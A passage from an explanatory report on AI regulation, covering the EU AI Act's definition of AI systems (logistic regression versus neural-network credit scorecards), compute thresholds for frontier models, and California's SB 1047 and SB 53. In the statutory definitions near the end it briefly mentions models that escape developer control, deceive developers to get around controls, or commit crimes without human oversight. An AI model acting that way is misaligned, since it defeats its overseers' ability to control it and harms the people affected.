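The paragraph is ambiguous about whether regression itself is exempt. It exempts systems that improve mathematical optimization, or that accelerate and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". This could mean that only software for speeding up a regression is exempt. But the Commission then writes that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". It adds that many years of established use could be a sign that a system does only basic data processing. German banks and insurers took the paragraph to exempt regression itself.

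The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, disagreed within a day. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) relies partly on the Commission's own distinction between improving a system's computational performance and adjusting its decision-making model. If an agency uses logistic regression to decide who is eligible for public assistance, the regression shapes the decision itself, so the exemption for optimization doesn't apply. Recital 12 also says that AI goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL reads this to mean that any one of the three is enough, and a regression is a model.

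ICCL calls the appeal to long use "bizarre", and it is a poor test of how software works, since researchers proposed neural networks in 1943. ICCL also objects that the Commission excludes simple prediction systems because of their performance, even though the Commission admits these systems may technically use machine learning.

The guidelines are easier to defend as a judgment about where regulators should spend their time. If every program that learns a number from data were AI, a shopkeeper who fits a line through last year's sales would be running an AI system. Data Protection Report suggests that the Commission may have favored established methods because the Act is meant for new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. Banks have decades of experience with regression. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act*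 (2026) points out that specialists can see how each variable affects the result, that banks validate and back-test their models, and that financial supervisors already check them.

The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) argues that firms have less reason to choose a transparent model over an opaque one if both bring the same legal burden.

These arguments give the industry a reasonable case for amending Article 3(1) to regulate regression more lightly, but the article doesn't mention transparency, supervision or age, so ICCL has the better reading of the current text. The shopkeeper is unlikely to face any requirements anyway. The Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face none under the Act, because the duties depend on what people use a system for.

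### One scorecard, two methods

Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted". It fits a logistic regression with three inputs: debt as a percentage of income (D), payments missed in the past year (M) and years in the current job (Y). With invented numbers, the result might be:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −3 + 0.02D + 0.8M − 0.1Y

Here p is the probability of default, and log is the natural logarithm. An applicant with debts of 50% of income, two missed payments and five years in the job gets −3 + 1 + 1.6 − 0.5 = −0.9, which is a 29% chance of default. Without the missed payments, the total would be −2.5 and the chance about 8%. Anyone can see from the equation how much the missed payments raise the applicant's estimated chance of default.

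The bank could instead train a neural network on the same records and inputs. The network passes the three numbers through layers of calculations that use perhaps thousands of learned weights. The effect of a missed payment may depend on the applicant's debts and job history in a way that nobody can work out by reading the weights.

| Element | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
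| Machine-based | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes on the Commission's reading, no according to the actuaries | Yes |
| Adaptiveness | None between updates, and none required | The same |
| Objective | Predict past defaults as accurately as possible | The same |
| Inference | Learns four numbers from data, but the Commission appears to exempt it | Learns thousands of numbers from data, so yes |
| Output | A probability of default | The same |
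| Influence | Helps decide who gets a loan | The same |

The actuaries argue that regression lacks autonomy, adaptiveness and inference, because experts specify the equation and it stays fixed until they update it. Adaptiveness is optional, so a system can lack it and still meet the definition. Experts do choose the inputs and the form of the equation, but the data determine the 0.8, so people have not defined all the rules. The bank can also freeze its neural network between updates, and the same applicant will then get the same score every time.

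The remaining difference is how easy the model is to read. The actuaries illustrate this with two models of motor insurance claims, using data they generated. The regression's predictions changed smoothly with the driver's age and the other inputs, while the neural network's were irregular in places and sometimes reversed direction. This difference is real but a matter of degree, because a neural network with one output unit and no intermediate layers can be the same equation as a logistic regression. A developer can then add units one at a time, and Article 3(1) does not specify the point at which the scorecard becomes AI.

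The legal consequences are all-or-nothing. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", as DLA Piper (2026) quotes it. The high-risk rules will apply to such systems from December 2, 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). A bank with the neural network will then have to comply, while a bank with the regression will not if the exemption holds, even if it rejects the same people for the same reasons. The Act also excludes systems already in use before a cut-off date until their design changes significantly, so some old scorecards may avoid the rules even if the exemption fails.

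Banks can also combine the methods. A neural network might turn a year of transactions into a "spending stability" score, which the bank then feeds into a logistic regression. The German Banking Industry Committee accepts that this could be an AI system, because a component other than the regression shapes the decision. It would consider how the whole system works instead of whether it contains a regression. This is a more sensible test than the age of the method, though an inspector would need access to the entire process to apply it.

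EU data protection law already has a test that treats both scorecards alike, because it does not depend on how the score is calculated. The test comes from the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* discusses. In that case, a credit agency calculated a probability and left the lending decision to a bank. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

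### Later guidance and court cases

The Commission has not resolved the dispute. Its November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act left the definition unchanged, which ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, called a major source of uncertainty. In April 2026, the German banks and insurers wrote of indications that the EU's AI Office might extend the definition to common statistical methods. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for comment in May, confirm that a system must be an AI system before it can be high-risk, and refer readers to the 2025 guidelines for what that means.

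Financial authorities have sought an exemption for regression models elsewhere in the Act. In March 2026 the European Central Bank proposed clarifying that linear and logistic regression in credit scoring should generally not count as high-risk, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, asked for a clearer definition in April, according to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU’s AI Act* (2026). It argued that insurers have used a broader family of regression models since the 1980s and that these models are not autonomous. EIOPA pressed the Commission again in July with its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). These requests suggest that not everyone trusts the guidelines to keep regression outside the Act.

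The first cases to invoke the Act's main provisions had reached the Court of Justice by May 2026 (Smith, *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, 2026). One is a dispute between two insurers in Bulgaria, in which an expert used software to simulate a road accident (MLex, *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court*, 2026). The Bulgarian court asked whether a high-risk AI system includes software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". Nearly all software generates automated outcomes, so the answer could greatly affect the definition. But the case is still pending, and the judges may never reach that question. EU Law Radar notes that the relevant high-risk category covers systems for judicial authorities, and a court-appointed expert is not a judicial authority.

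### How American statutes define AI

The first US federal statute to define AI was the defense authorization act of 2018. Its definition has five alternatives, and a system needs to meet only one. They include systems that learn from experience, systems "designed to think or act like a human" and techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". Judging whether someone will repay a loan is a cognitive task, so the regression scorecard would probably qualify. In the Aspen Digital handbook, Mark Dalton warns that the "cognitive task" phrase could cover basic statistical models and encourage "AI washing", in which people label ordinary software as AI to win funding or prestige. But the law was meant to coordinate the Defense Department's AI work and budget, and an overly broad definition does less harm there than in a law that fines companies.

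In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress used the OECD's 2019 wording and added three functions: perceiving environments, turning those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and using the models to suggest information or actions. The definition names no technique, which should help it last. It also doesn't mention generating content, because Congress wrote it before ChatGPT. Nathan Walker, who analyzes the definition in the handbook, calls this omission its most notable disadvantage, but adds that the definition arguably covers generative AI systems anyway, since they work by prediction. Walker also criticizes the definition's phrase "human-defined objectives", because developers increasingly design AI agents to define their own intentions and work semi-independently.

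Colorado's AI Act of 2024 borrowed the OECD's revised wording but left out autonomy and adaptiveness. Any machine-based system that "infers" how to generate outputs could qualify, including statistical and even rule-based systems, according to Rumman Chowdhury's chapter. Legislators narrowed the law by applying its main duties only to systems used for consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans. Tools like calculators and spell-checkers were exempt unless they made such decisions. A bank could hardly have avoided these duties by arguing that its scorecard used an old method. Under this approach, the definition of AI matters less, and disputes shift to what counts as a consequential decision.

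### Where a model ends and a system begins

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Companies therefore need to know which of the two they are making or changing. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but not "AI model" on its own.

The scorecard's model is easy to distinguish from the wider system. The model is the equation and its learned numbers, and the system also includes the form that collects the applicant's details, the cut-off for refusing a loan and the screen that shows the result. The distinction is more complicated for a chatbot because its answers also depend on standing instructions, content filters and documents it looks up.

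*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models and related terms. Most of the definitions in regulations and technical standards go back to the OECD. In 2022 the OECD described models as representations of a system's environment, but by 2024 it described a model as a core component that a system uses to produce outputs. The later description fits a chatbot better, since a large language model produces the outputs itself and doesn't obviously represent any environment.

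Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its architecture and trained parameters. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, a company that retrains the parameters changes the model, while one that only rewrites a chatbot's standing instructions changes the system but not the model. An auditor could check whether the model changed by comparing the parameters before and after.

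The boundary between model and system has already mattered in two cases. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components they had added to the system had drawn out the obscene responses. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, then allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but the model may still have contained the data.

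Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, used the distinction in its defense, arguing that its recognition algorithm was neutral and separate from its database of facial data. Clearview could continue operating in most of the United States, but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law, so a better definition of "model" might not have changed the outcome.

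## Which models are "frontier" or pose "systemic risk"?

Some AI laws apply only to the most capable models, so lawmakers have to define which models those are. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and "systemic risk" as large-scale risk from the most capable of these models. A model is in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers can't apply this test in advance because they don't know how capable their model will be or what their rivals are about to release.

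Lawmakers have therefore mostly relied on training compute, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the leading model of the time, so the 10^26 threshold was meant for later models. In December 2023, EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25, which put GPT-4 above it.

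The 10^26 threshold is still in use, although Trump has revoked Biden's order. California adopted it in 2025 in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier laws with the same threshold, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. South Korea uses it too, as does the Great American AI Act, a proposed federal law.

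### How to count the operations

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, using two numbers it has to choose anyway:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

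Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations. That is nine times the EU's threshold and 10% below the American one.

Fairly ordinary design choices can move a model across either line. If the developer uses another 1.5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and learns from its successes, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^26, just over the American line. If the model is instead a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only part of the network, the developer counts only the parameters in use. If those are a tenth of the model's trillion parameters, the original 9 × 10^25 falls to 9 × 10^24, below both lines.

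### How a developer can rebut the EU's presumption

The EU's 10^25 line creates a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the law treats a model above the line as posing systemic risk unless its developer proves otherwise. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model "exceptionally" does not pose systemic risks despite the compute. The most useful evidence would be about capability. For example, a developer whose training run went badly could show that its model scores far below the leading ones on standard tests. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its systemic-risk status and the developer must assess and reduce those risks.

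The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and reach, and presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer can ask for a reassessment, but not until six months after the designation. The EU's threshold is thus a default that officials can correct in both directions, which leaves some uncertainty for developers whose models are near it.

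### General-purpose models and the firms that modify them

Lighter duties, such as documentation, apply to general-purpose models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. The Act describes such a model as showing "significant generality", a vague phrase that the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* explained in July 2025. A model generally qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the final text with an earlier draft, which suggested 10^22.

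The threshold of 10^23 operations is only an indication. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission declined to give an exhaustive list or method. A large model that can only transcribe speech may exceed the threshold and still not count, because it does only one thing. The threshold is also low enough that some models above it can run on a phone. PPC Land reports that the guidelines' eight reference models have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train.

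Many firms train an existing model further on their own data. The Commission set the point at which such a firm becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, at one third of the compute used to train the original. If the firm doesn't know that figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. A hospital group that uses 10^21 operations to adapt a model trained with 9 × 10^25 to medical records is far below the 3 × 10^25 cutoff, so it can leave the provider's duties to the original developer.

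The one-third threshold is arbitrary, and a change that takes very little compute can be dangerous, for example if it removes a model's training to refuse harmful requests. But without a threshold, thousands of firms that fine-tune models would have to document work they didn't do.

### The 10^26 line and the $500 million test

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the first training run and all the developer's later work on the model, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

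The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025).

The revenue test exempts small firms, but it can also exempt a company with plenty of money and little revenue. A startup that raises $2 billion from investors and spends it on a 3 × 10^26 FLOP training run, without selling anything, is a frontier developer but not a "large" one. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered this startup, because it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. New York later adopted California's revenue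 test. The test also takes time to reflect growth. A company whose sales take off in March doesn't become "large" until the following January, and it may have released several models by then.

California and the EU have different rules for companies that further train someone else's model. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds 5 × 10^25 of its own. Because the added compute is more than a third of the original, the EU treats the company as the provider of a new model with systemic risk. California defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross its threshold of 10^26 operations. The natural reading is that only the company's own compute counts, so it would not be a frontier developer, however capable its model, because it used only half that amount.

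### How well does compute track capability?

More compute generally makes a better model if everything else stays the same. The trouble is that everything else changes quickly.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. That year it also projected that about ten models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 would by 2030. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer among the most capable. GPT-4 is still above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although much cheaper models now outperform it.

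The line can also miss models that are among the most capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published relevant evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), which discusses pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the loss of several OpenAI models alongside their scores on a capability index.

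| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss (error in predicting text) after pretraining, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. OpenAI had given o1 much more reinforcement learning, and it reasons at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, yet scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet have nearly identical loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

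The legal compute thresholds count an operation spent on reinforcement learning the same as one spent on pretraining. If the reinforcement learning operation adds more capability, a developer can make a model much more capable without getting much closer to the threshold. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the most recent two years as in the two years before. It dates the speed-up to April 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

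None of the thresholds include the operations a model performs while answering. A model's results may differ greatly depending on whether it works on a problem for a minute or for ten hours, but its training compute is the same.

Developers can also save compute through distillation, training a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". Suppose training a student with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations. If a teacher with a trillion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, that took about 2 × 10^24 more, since producing a token takes only two operations per parameter. The EU counts synthetic data generation toward the total, which puts the student just over its threshold at 1.1 × 10^25. The student is still far below the threshold in California's SB 53, which doesn't mention synthetic data. Neither total includes the teacher's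 own training, which may be the source of most of the student's ability. New York's June 2025 version addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

Finally, developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. If efficiency triples every year, which is at the low end of published estimates, a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would need about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold.

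### What Anthropic's disclosure means for the state laws

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high, so projections such as Epoch AI's may overstate how many models exceed the American threshold.

The figure apparently covers all training, not only pretraining. *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post (backslashN, 2026), relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that it includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Had it covered only pretraining, California's rule on later training might have pushed some of these models over the threshold. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. This is an outsider's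 inference, but the legal consequences depend on whether it is correct.

If at least one Claude model is above the threshold, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. But most of SB 53's duties apply only to a developer's frontier models. Anthropic would have to publish a safety framework that applies to Mythos, for instance, while it could release a smaller Claude model without the transparency report required for each new frontier model. It also would not have to report a serious incident caused by the smaller model to the state, because under the statute developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with models below the threshold.

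If no Claude model exceeded the threshold, Anthropic would not be a frontier developer, however large its revenue. The same would be true in any state that uses California's definitions and the same threshold.

Under California's cumulative count, some later versions could still qualify as frontier models. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on a base model and releases it, then spends 3 × 10^25 on an improved version and 2 × 10^25 on improving that one. The third release has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model, though it may be only slightly better than the second. If the developer starts again with a new base model, the count returns to zero. This gives a developer near the threshold some reason to start again, which is an odd incentive for a safety law to create, though engineering considerations probably matter more.

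In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. Training a single model with 10^26 operations would cost far less. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At that rate, the run would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent in three months. Most of the rest presumably goes to serving customers, running experiments and training other models, which a threshold for a single model doesn't count.

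### The case for compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the best-known defense of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They see compute as a first filter that picks out models for a closer look, after which regulators use other evidence to decide how dangerous each one is. A threshold used this way only has to be easy to apply and right fairly often.

Compute is easier to verify than most alternatives. An auditor who distrusts a developer's parameter count can estimate compute from its chips. For example, 20,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed perform about 6 × 10^25 operations. A developer that reported 10^25 would have to explain the difference. The two sides might disagree about whether the chips ran at 35% or 45% of peak speed, but that is a much narrower dispute than whether a model is "among the most capable".

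SB 53 lists what California's Department of Technology must consider when it recommends changes to the definitions. According to the department, the list includes whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on all three, but it gets worse every year at identifying the most capable models.

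*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. Anthropic's disclosure strengthens this objection. It is acceptable for a first filter to select some harmless models for closer review, but if it misses models that advance the frontier, those models are not reviewed. The EU can designate such models individually, so the objection is stronger against California's law than against the EU's.

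### Testing the model or the company instead

Lawmakers could regulate models by their capabilities. A law might cover any model that gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Such a law would be closer to what people are worried about, but developers wouldn't know whether it applied to a model until they had built it. They would also have a reason to run weak tests, because a model that scored poorly would be exempt.

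Pretraining loss is another candidate measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, that developers can shift the number by changing how they train or evaluate, and that a cap would push them toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not levels. Kaplan would track several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would give a fuller picture, but legislators would have trouble turning it into a yes-or-no test.

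A third approach is to regulate companies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with annual AI research spending of $1 billion as a possible trigger. A ballot proposal on file with the California Attorney General, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several such tests beside the 10^26 line:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
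- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- more than 500 employees working on AI

An accountant can check most of these company-level measures. A company also can't avoid coverage by making one model more efficient, since it spends the savings elsewhere. But a company-level test can cover a large firm whose models are unremarkable and miss a small team that distills a powerful one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, expressed skepticism about generic company-level thresholds. It described compute as the most attractive cost-based measure, though best used in combination with other measures.

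That advice looks less convincing now that a leading company has put most of its models below the compute threshold. A rule that covered companies based on their spending, and also covered newcomers whose models passed a compute threshold, would have applied to all of Anthropic's models in 2026. California may be moving in this direction. In November 2026, state officials recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

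### Who can change the number?

A threshold that goes out of date does less harm if someone can change it quickly.

| Threshold | Who can change it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 10^26 | The commerce secretary, until Trump revoked the order | New technical conditions from the department |
| EU systemic risk, 10^25 | European Commission | A delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block |
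| EU general-purpose models, 10^23 | European Commission | Revised guidelines |
| California, 10^26 and $500 million | The legislature | A new statute |

A delegated act lets the Commission amend details of a law without reopening the whole law. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for changing the 10^25 threshold.

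California's legislators have twice considered giving a state body or official a similar power. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered a model if it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, or if a developer fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have set the compute threshold from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis of one version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, according to the Assembly's analysis of that bill.

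The department can only recommend changes. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official register, had listed no such report by August 2026. The department stopped taking public comments on June 1, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover many of the models that Anthropic described, but also older ones that nobody now considers frontier models.

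The department must also align its recommendation with any definition in federal law, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act with its 10^26 threshold, the department would have to either recommend keeping that number or explain why it no longer identifies frontier models.

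## What did "reasonable care" against catastrophe become in US state law?

California's legislators first tried to give developers of frontier models a broad duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe, in a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since then mostly require developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. The vetoed bill already contained most of these specific duties, so they did not develop from the broad one. Legislators kept versions of them when they dropped the broad duty.

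### The duty of reasonable care in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. "Other grave harms" of comparable severity counted too. The bill did not specify a number for mass casualties. It would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm.

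The bill also contained more specific duties. Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and be able to shut the model down.

The attorney general would have enforced the bill in court. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a judge would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. None of these would have been conclusive.

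Suppose a developer checks whether its model helps with biological weapons by asking it 200 questions, and the model refuses them all. Its rivals also hire virologists and test copies of their models with the refusals trained out. If someone later used the first model to make a pathogen, the attorney general would point to the rivals' tests. If no rival ran such tests, the developer would have a better defense, but not a complete one. In 1932, a US court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, although radios were not yet standard on tugs.

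The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later proposed a well-known way to judge reasonable care, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In its modern form, a firm should take the precaution if

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a more thorough test costs $2 million and the possible harm is $10 billion. If the test reduces the probability by one in a thousand, it is worth $10 million, and skipping it is careless. If the reduction is only one in 100,000, the test is worth $100,000, and a reasonable firm could skip it. Accident records would help to estimate P for an older technology, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so two expert witnesses could give estimates that differ by a factor of 100 and both sound sensible.

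A developer whose violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $140 million, the limits would have been $14 million and $42 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, such as an order to stop a release before anyone was hurt.

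### Was the duty unworkable?

Critics of California's AI safety bill argued that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no possible use of a model could lead to catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech called this "virtually impossible", according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill*. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it specified did not mean full or practical certainty. Legislators replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", and Brookings thinks the misreading probably contributed to its removal.

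Supporters replied that this was nothing new. Negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care, and a company that doesn't may have to pay for the foreseeable harm that results.

They were right about the phrase, but the bill would have applied it differently. In an ordinary negligence case, someone who has been harmed must show that the company's carelessness caused the harm. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have acted on a risk alone. Courts can also compare a surgeon's conduct with what other surgeons normally do, but frontier developers in 2024 had few settled practices to compare, and Brookings acknowledges that testing methods were still developing. The critics' concern about uncertainty was therefore fair, though the bill never required a guarantee.

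According to *Guide to SB 1047* by the blogger thezvi, a developer would also have been responsible for versions of its model that others fine-tuned with less than $10 million of computing power. This mattered most to companies that publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the bill's shutdown requirement as one of its most controversial parts. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes one.

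In his veto message, Newsom mainly objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. His veto therefore didn't settle whether "reasonable care" was a workable standard.

Newsom then commissioned the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts published in June 2025. The report focused on helping the public and the state learn what developers were doing. CSIS notes that it treated transparency as a way to advance safety research and proposed that independent experts test models for dangers and weaknesses. This approach gives legislators better evidence before they decide which precautions to require. An analysis by the California Assembly warned that if legislators wait for that evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late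 to reduce the risk.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, by the same author as SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener, in September 2025. Legislators credited the experts' report in its opening findings. According to the text in AGORA, the main duties are these:

- A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
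- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.
- Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose.
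- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
- Frontier developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for these risks who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must also let those employees raise concerns anonymously, update them every month and inform directors every quarter.

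Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

SB 53 also has more exact figures than SB 1047. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

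The reporting deadline is exact too, but it applies to few incidents. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer has to report the theft itself only if it results in death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. If a model escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's computers, the developer generally has to report this only if someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic. There is an exception when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

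The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. This penalty applies only to large developers. A startup with a frontier model and little revenue must report incidents within 15 days, but the act sets no fine if it doesn't.

Legislators softened several of these terms late in the process. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. CSIS reports that they also added an outside audit requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

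### How New York dropped its ban on unreasonable risk

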